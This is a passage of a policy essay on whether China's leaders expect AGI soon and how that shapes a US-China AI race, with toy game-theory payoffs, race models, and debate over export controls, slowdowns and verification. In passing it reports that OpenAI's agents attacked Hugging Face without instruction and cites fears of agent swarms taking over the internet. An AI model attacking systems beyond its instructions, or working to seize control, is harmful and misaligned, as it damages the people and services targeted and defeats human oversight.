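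The leadership's entry under "near" is the most disputed cell in the table. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers remain unconvinced that AGI is imminent. They say the advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. This is useful evidence for the skeptics, because leaders with little technical training depend on these advisers. But it dates from 2025, before the warnings of 2026, and leaders don't always believe their advisers.

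### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers help show why people who have read the same documents disagree about that cell. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that China's leaders expect AGI within years. She learns that Beijing has refused foreign chips, which she judges three times as likely if the leaders don't expect AGI soon as if they do. Her odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Then a Party journal publishes a warning about an intelligence explosion, which she judges 2.5 times as likely if the leaders do expect AGI soon as if they don't. Her odds rise to 2.5 to 12, or about 17%.

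Her colleague also starts at 20% and agrees with her about the warning. But he thinks the chip refusal is only 1.5 times as likely without the belief as with it, because self-reliance would also help in a long race. He ends at about 29%. They agree on every fact, and their estimates differ only because they weigh the chip refusal differently.

Believers and skeptics disagree largely about ratios like this one, and partly about starting points. A believer who began at 50% and used the first analyst's ratios would end at about 45%.

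The colleague's lower ratio seems more reasonable for the belief as stated in the calculation, because "within years" could mean eight years, which would leave time to build a chip industry first. The higher ratio suits the narrower belief that AGI is two or three years away and that the first country to build it wins. Beijing's refusal was also only partial. ETO reports that early in 2026 the government authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance under restrictive licences, but that the companies had not yet placed orders. Officials were also considering a quota of Chinese chips for every H200 order. These restrictions are easier to reconcile with a leadership that expected AGI fairly soon than a total ban would be.

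The method goes wrong if an analyst counts the same evidence more than once. Xi's July speech, Zhong Yan's commentary on it and the November article in *Qiushi* may all reflect one decision to talk more about losing control of AI. If the first analyst treated them as three independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2.5, her estimate would rise from 8% to 57%.

Skeptics can also make the mistake of counting related sources as independent. Chan cites ChinaTalk for his reading of the 2023 *People's Daily* article, a reading that underplays the phrase "strong AI". Transformer's history of the race story draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. These four sources therefore provide fewer than four independent judgements in support of the skeptic view.

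### Recurring errors

Chan thinks people in Washington tend to project their own ideas onto Beijing and assume that if the United States is racing to AGI, China must be too. According to Snyder, Jervis argued decades earlier that decision-makers in general tend to see what they expect. They overestimate how much of the harm a rival does is intentional, and underestimate how much the rival is reacting to them.

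Chan told Congress that China has a programme resembling the Manhattan Project, but that its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips. He said American restrictions, beginning under the first Trump administration, intensified that effort. An American looking for a Chinese crash programme will therefore find one, and may mistake a response to American policy for a race to AGI.

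American officials also often speak of China as if it were one person, as Jacob Helberg did in his remark to Reuters about a Chinese race to AGI. ChinaTalk admits that its own debate question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Chinese analysts treat America in much the same way. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers, in their reactions to DeepMind's AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

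Both sides sometimes infer intentions from abilities. A 2026 article in The Wire China says the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shocked those who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. The models are good evidence of the laboratories' intentions, because building models of that quality takes deliberate effort. But the article blames the misconception on analysts who took Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China isn't AGI-pilled, and those analysts may still be right about Beijing. ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes the opposite mistake of inferring a lack of intent from a lack of ability, concluding "It's not a race — it's a rout" after comparing the valuations of Chinese and American start-ups.

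Silence is also easy to misread. Skeptics have treated Xi's failure to mention AGI in April 2025 as a lack of interest, although he didn't mention chatbots either. Believers can treat it as secrecy. Chan reasonably replies that a government hiding an interest in AGI would probably stop its companies' founders from talking about it in public, which China's censors could easily do but haven't done.

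The worst error is to hold a view that no evidence could refute. ChinaTalk's Believer comes close to this by dismissing Ding's promise of restraint as diplomacy. If reassuring statements are always treated as insincere and aggressive ones as sincere, nothing a Chinese official says can count against the belief in a race. Some skeptics have the same habit. They can translate every official mention of AGI as "general-purpose AI", attribute every founder's statement to marketing and explain every data centre by demand from cloud customers. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct, but a skeptic who applies them to every case is no longer testing their view against the evidence.

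### What would change minds

The best protection against that error is to say in advance what would count as being wrong. Skeptics have done this better than believers. Chan and ChinaTalk both named changes to watch for. Taking account of what has happened since, a skeptic should move towards the believer position if:

- Beijing admits the H200s stored in Hong Kong and sends most of them to a few leading laboratories;
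- the state takes chips or data centres from their owners and uses them for a single training effort;
- the Commerce Ministry refuses an export licence for a leading model that poses no obvious cyber risk;
- a national plan gives general AI a deadline, a budget or a responsible agency;
- several leading researchers leave their companies and stop publishing, or founders suddenly stop using the term AGI.

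Some signs of centralisation would not show a commitment to AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the new five-year plan, one contributor notes that the plan reasserts central authority over where China builds computing capacity. This is meant to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres that nobody needs. Central control would count against the skeptic's position only if it started to concentrate chips among the developers training the best models.

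Believers have published less about what would prove them wrong. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* proposed a "watchboard" for monitoring advanced AI in China, with lists of indicators and keywords. This is a sensible way to notice a growing AGI effort. But research institutes will go on using the keywords whether or not the leadership cares about AGI, so believers also need to name some results that would lower their confidence. They should move towards the skeptic position if:

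- Beijing keeps refusing the H200s through 2027, even though Washington now restricts the renting of chips abroad;
- a Chinese company builds a model clearly better than any American one, and Beijing lets it publish the weights;
- Chinese laboratories get plenty of good chips and still use most of them to serve customers;
- Zhipu spends its new money on sales, or DeepSeek turns to consumer products;
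- officials keep setting targets for adoption each year and never set one for general AI.

None of these tests would settle the matter for good, because intentions change. Patell and Guest note that the standard theory of costly signals assumes a government's aims stay fixed, whereas leaders are replaced or change their minds. In July 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thought that a relaxed view of China's approach might be right, but might also be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong". The speaker was sure the Chinese government could change course if AI began to look much scarier. Such a change would probably appear first in chip policy, since Beijing could approve the H200s quickly, while the next five-year plan isn't due until 2031.

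## How China's beliefs affect the race

American officials need to know what China intends only if the answer would change what they do. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when it would.

### A game with two choices

Suppose the United States and China can each either "race" or "pace", which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. The table shows the value of each outcome to the United States, where higher numbers are better.

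| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 3 | 0 |
| US races | 2.5 | 1 |

The United States does best if both countries pace themselves. If it races alone, it gains a bigger lead but has less time to make its systems safe, so it ends up slightly worse off. If both race, it faces the danger without the extra lead. If only the United States paces itself, China may pull ahead.

Let p be the probability that China paces. If the United States paces, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. If it races, it gets 2.5 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 1.5p. Pacing is better when 3p is greater than 1 + 1.5p, which is when p is above two thirds. The better choice in this game therefore depends on the estimate of Chinese intent. A president should race if they think there is a 60% chance that China will pace, but should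 pace if they think the chance is 70%.

Someone who thinks that the only country with superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else might change 2.5 to 4. Racing then averages 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pacing. The United States should therefore race even if it is certain that China will pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so evidence about China's beliefs can't change the choice.

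American believers often assume both that China is racing and that the winner takes everything. If the second assumption is right, they don't need the first to justify racing. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies a payoff for winning alone closer to 4 than 2.5. Skeptics who want the United States to slow down need to assume both that China will probably pace and that sharing a safer world with China is better than winning alone. Showing that Beijing isn't AGI-pilled doesn't establish either assumption. Chinese companies could keep improving their models just to sell them, which would count as racing in this game.

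The threshold also depends on the value of 0 for pacing alone. If the United States would lose only part of its lead by slowing down alone, that result might be worth 0.8. With racing alone back at 2.5, the threshold would fall from two thirds to two sevenths, or about 29%. If pacing alone were worth more than 1, pacing would be the better choice whatever China did.

### How information makes a race more dangerous

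*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much danger rival AI teams would accept to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

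A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The three authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety level. They do this for three different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

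| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Half enmity, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, close races are dangerous because the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.3 at full enmity, but 0.6 at half the enmity.

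More information sometimes makes the teams safer. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, the teams are safer when they know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams, the 0% in the first row rises to 60%.

The model is about what teams know of their rivals' abilities, and no team in it doubts the value of winning. It also gives every team the same enmity, so it can't represent a race between an American government that fears losing and a Chinese one that doesn't much mind coming second. But it suggests that news of a Chinese AI model nearly as good as the best American one could make American companies less careful, whatever Beijing intends.

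### How far a lead lets America slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks a larger lead allows more caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI progress has become much faster since the summer because AI is increasingly able to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

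China limits how long a slowdown Amodei is willing to accept. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

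He had made a similar argument in February 2025. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted to use export controls to keep a two-year lead and spend part of it on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead. Anthropic would benefit commercially from rules that held back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't affect whether he's right.

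His argument requires only that Chinese companies keep up their speed when American ones slow down, whether or not Beijing believes in AGI. There is good reason to doubt that they could. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. This "drafting" includes distillation, buying training data a few months later at a lower price, and copying methods that American companies have already proved.

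ChinaTalk puts China about 6–7 months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13–14 months if China were not drafting behind American labs. The longer estimate draws on work by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half.

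Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relationship is steady, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose roughly three months of their lead. If they instead held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. In the game, this makes pacing alone worth more than 0 and lowers the threshold.

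But a follower can keep learning from models that are already public until it catches up, so a long enough slowdown could still erase the lead. The evidence on distillation is also thin. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American models, so a later American slowdown will slow them less.

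Amodei is therefore right that the United States' lead over China limits how long it can safely slow down, but the limit is probably longer than the measured gap suggests.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

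Qian attributes this to anxiety more than to the actual gap. When people learn that Chinese models are months behind, they point to something else China has, such as its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips. Others cite the Chinese researchers who have returned from America. Yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. People also expect China's surveillance to give it an advantage in training data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web's content, and companies increasingly need specialised data that surveillance doesn't provide.

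In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead as large as e is enough for complete safety when all competitors know how far ahead or behind they are. American politics has no such threshold. If officials add a new measure of who is ahead each time they win on the last one, widening the lead will never persuade them to slow down, and this part of Amodei's plan will fail.

Qian's argument is weaker for a long American slowdown, because she asks whether each Chinese advantage would matter during a limited period of pacing. Over several years, China could learn to make better chips and then use its electricity to run them, so an advantage that wouldn't matter in a six-month slowdown could matter in a five-year one.

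American companies have also begun to slow down without agreeing on a safe lead. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also proposed a possible waiting period of 60–90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. Six weeks is a small part of a six- or seven-month lead, and it is much easier for one company to wait than for Congress to make them all wait. But the delay shows that anxiety about China doesn't prevent every slowdown.

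### Decisive strategic advantage

The change from 2.5 to 4 in the game depends largely on the belief that first place is decisive, an idea known in Washington as "decisive strategic advantage". Transformer reports that this idea became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China is real, although he doubts that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. He is skeptical of claims like the one he attributes to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that a China with superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient.

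Sheehan's two opinions are somewhat at odds. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone has to be better than pacing together, and the usual reason to think it is better is that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Without that advantage, racing alone may be worth only 2.5, compared with 3 for pacing together, in which case each country would be willing to pace if it trusted the other enough. His opinions are still consistent if a smaller prize, such as a lead in cyberattacks, makes racing alone worth more than 3. He may also be using "prisoner's dilemma" loosely, to mean that each side is afraid to slow down first.

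A country that doubts the decisive advantage may still face the dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 if the winner dominates and 2.5 otherwise. Its average value is above 3 once the chance of dominance exceeds one in fifteen. The nuclear specialists Sheehan cites know existing weapons well, but they can't easily rule out a one-in-fifteen chance involving machines that nobody has built. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei describes such machines as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 10 million people of Nobel prize-winning ability in every field. Such machines might give the country that has them enormous economic and scientific power, even if it couldn't disarm a nuclear rival.

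The figure of 10, however, assumes that the winner controls its machine, which people who want to slow down doubt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes this objection to Amodei. He also asks how a marginal lead in AI models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States neared the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A nuclear-armed government that expected to become permanently subservient would have a strong reason to sabotage American data centres, or do worse, before that happened. Belief in a decisive advantage could therefore start a conflict even if the advantage doesn't exist.

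### Can the race story make itself true?

If China's payoffs mirror America's in the first version of the game, China should also pace only if it thinks the United States is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Each government then has to guess what the other expects it to do. An American official who says the United States will race regardless gives China a reason to race, which makes the predicted Chinese race more likely.

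Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue that the story of a US-China race to AGI misrepresents China's priorities, serves the AI industry and risks becoming self-fulfilling. One of them summarises the argument in Transformer, with examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times.

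But companies in the industry use the story for different purposes. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The article's account of what China is doing is more persuasive about the leadership than about the companies. It cites the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised as a sign of how little Chinese companies were investing in AGI, but Zhipu and DeepSeek have since raised much larger sums.

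The claim that the race narrative is self-fulfilling has some direct support. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan. According to the plan's first line, the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant in a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

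American talk of an AGI race does not seem to have strongly affected Beijing's view of AGI. Chinese leaders have heard such talk for years, including a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Yet by December 2026 there was still no public sign of a state AGI project, and Beijing was refusing chips that would have helped to build one. American policy has had a much clearer effect on China's drive to make its own chips. That chip race could eventually give China the computing power to compete for AGI.

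### A follower that doesn't believe in AGI

The game doesn't include a company that speeds up and slows down with its rival, yet many Chinese companies describe themselves as fast followers. Such companies can narrow the American lead without believing in AGI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, says China's national strategy is to follow rather than lead in AI models. According to the post, China accepts being a year or two behind while it learns to make better chips, and meanwhile tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. The post argues that the Chinese would be much less relaxed about this gap if they believed in superintelligence. A year later, ChinaTalk estimated the gap at only six or seven months, less than the post said China was willing to accept.

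Ordinary commercial motives can explain Chinese companies' efforts to build better programming models. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with American models in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi collected customers' coding sessions. A company that makes phones can want a good programming model without being interested in AGI. But programming is also the skill an AI most needs to improve other AI systems. These companies may therefore be narrowing the gap that matters most for recursive self-improvement without aiming for it.

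Amodei's worry about the lead is therefore reasonable even if the skeptics are right about Beijing. But if China is following the United States, it is also safer for the United States to slow down. If China copied whatever the United States did, both countries would pace or both would race. The United States would be choosing between a payoff of 3 for pacing and 1 for racing, so it should pace. That would remain true even if racing alone were worth 4, because the United States could never race alone. In practice, though, a follower can close the existing gap before it slows down.

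Laboratories that follow the leader may not copy its precautions. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories think they can rely on American work on alignment and security, which would benefit everyone if they did. In early 2025, according to Xataka, Amodei said DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at blocking dangerous information about biological weapons. A company can copy a model's ability to answer such questions without also training its own model to refuse them.

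### A government that sees no need for a deal

In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why China isn't already trying to slow AI research, given that its government readily suppresses things it considers harmful. He mentions a Chinese version of the trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto 6* with smoking, dancing and cleavage blurred out. The most likely reason is that Beijing doesn't regard losing control of AI as an urgent danger, despite the official warnings of 2026.

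A Chinese government that doubts superintelligence is coming is less dangerous as a rival, because it has no reason to take risks to reach it first. It also has little reason to sign an agreement to slow down. Suppose Beijing values unrestricted development by both countries at 2. It might value a joint slowdown at only 1.5, because the restrictions would reduce growth to prevent a disaster it doesn't expect. It would then refuse a deal even if it trusted Washington completely.

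The United States could offer something worth more than half a point to China, such as looser chip controls. But that would give China more computing power and shrink the US lead that Amodei wants to rely on if the deal breaks down.

Amodei has proposed an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and considers it barely possible. Cold War arms-control agreements had the advantage that both superpowers knew the other's missiles could destroy them. In his 2025 interview, Amodei said that China showed little interest in American safety initiatives, and that only a truly convincing danger to civilisation would change this. An AGI skeptic could more easily accept the "joint guardrails" that Trump said he and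 Xi had agreed to pursue in November 2026, at least where they concern people's role in military decisions.

Americans who try to persuade China's leaders that superintelligence is close take a risk, because those leaders might decide to build it first instead of negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher turned investor, warned in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would start taking AGI seriously. Evidence that nobody can control superintelligence is safer to share than evidence of how much power it would give its owner.

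### Policy at three levels of commitment

The right American policy depends on how far China's commitment to building AGI goes. China could be putting AI adoption first, with few companies seriously pursuing AGI. Its leading companies could be committed to AGI while the country's leadership cares more about adoption and self-sufficiency. Or the country's leadership could also expect AGI soon and put it ahead of other goals.

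| | Export controls | Joint slowdown | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | Narrow, aimed at military uses | Hard to negotiate and less necessary | Watch public evidence for changes |
| Committed companies | Aimed at large training runs and distillation | Needed for anything longer than the lead allows | Check the leading companies and largest clusters |
| Committed leadership | Strict, but more likely to provoke Beijing | Essential for any long slowdown | Track chips and inspect data centres |

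If China isn't pursuing AGI, the main argument for strict chip controls is much weaker. Several Trump administration officials also doubt that AGI is near, and Transformer reports that they would rather have the world, including China, run on American technology. Controls could still be worthwhile for keeping chips from the Chinese military or keeping fast followers from catching up.

If Chinese companies are committed to AGI but the leadership is cautious, controls on training matter most. The American rule on remote access to chips already targets training, and Beijing has further limited its companies' supply of chips by refusing the H200s. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the three bills Amodei supported in November would tighten controls further. thezvi also supports the bills, but thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that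 China is therefore a weaker objection to slowing down.

The case for strict chip controls is strongest if China's leaders are committed to building AGI, since every chip China gets might then go into a race. But the controls would also be more dangerous in that case, because Beijing would see them as an attempt to win that race. Attacks in Chinese state media on American calls for a slowdown suggest that this is already happening to some extent. If the American government wants both the largest possible lead and a joint slowdown, it has to explain why China should agree to stay behind.

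Holding finished American models back for testing would be reasonable at all three levels, even without a treaty, because Chinese companies would have less to copy in the meantime. A slowdown long enough to use up the American lead would require Chinese laboratories to slow down too. At the middle level, Beijing could make them do so through its existing powers over companies, if it saw a reason to.

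Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS, a Washington think tank, argue that US-China agreements on AI need verification rather than trust. In the game, verification would help even if it weren't certain to catch cheating. If the United States could discover within weeks that China had resumed racing, it would lose little by having paced alone, and might value that result at 0.8 instead of 0. It could then agree to pace even if it saw only a 29% chance that China would keep its word. Quick detection also makes cheating less attractive, because the other side would resume racing before the cheater had gained much.

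Amodei thinks the key to checking any promise to slow down is to have independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI has followed. thezvi reports that the companies are not giving the evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If American companies won't fully open their laboratories to evaluators they chose themselves, they are unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Beijing would also want proof that American companies had slowed down, and it has no reason to accept an American evaluator's word. Satellites, which could count missile launchers for SALT, can't replace inspectors here because they can't show what a data centre is computing.
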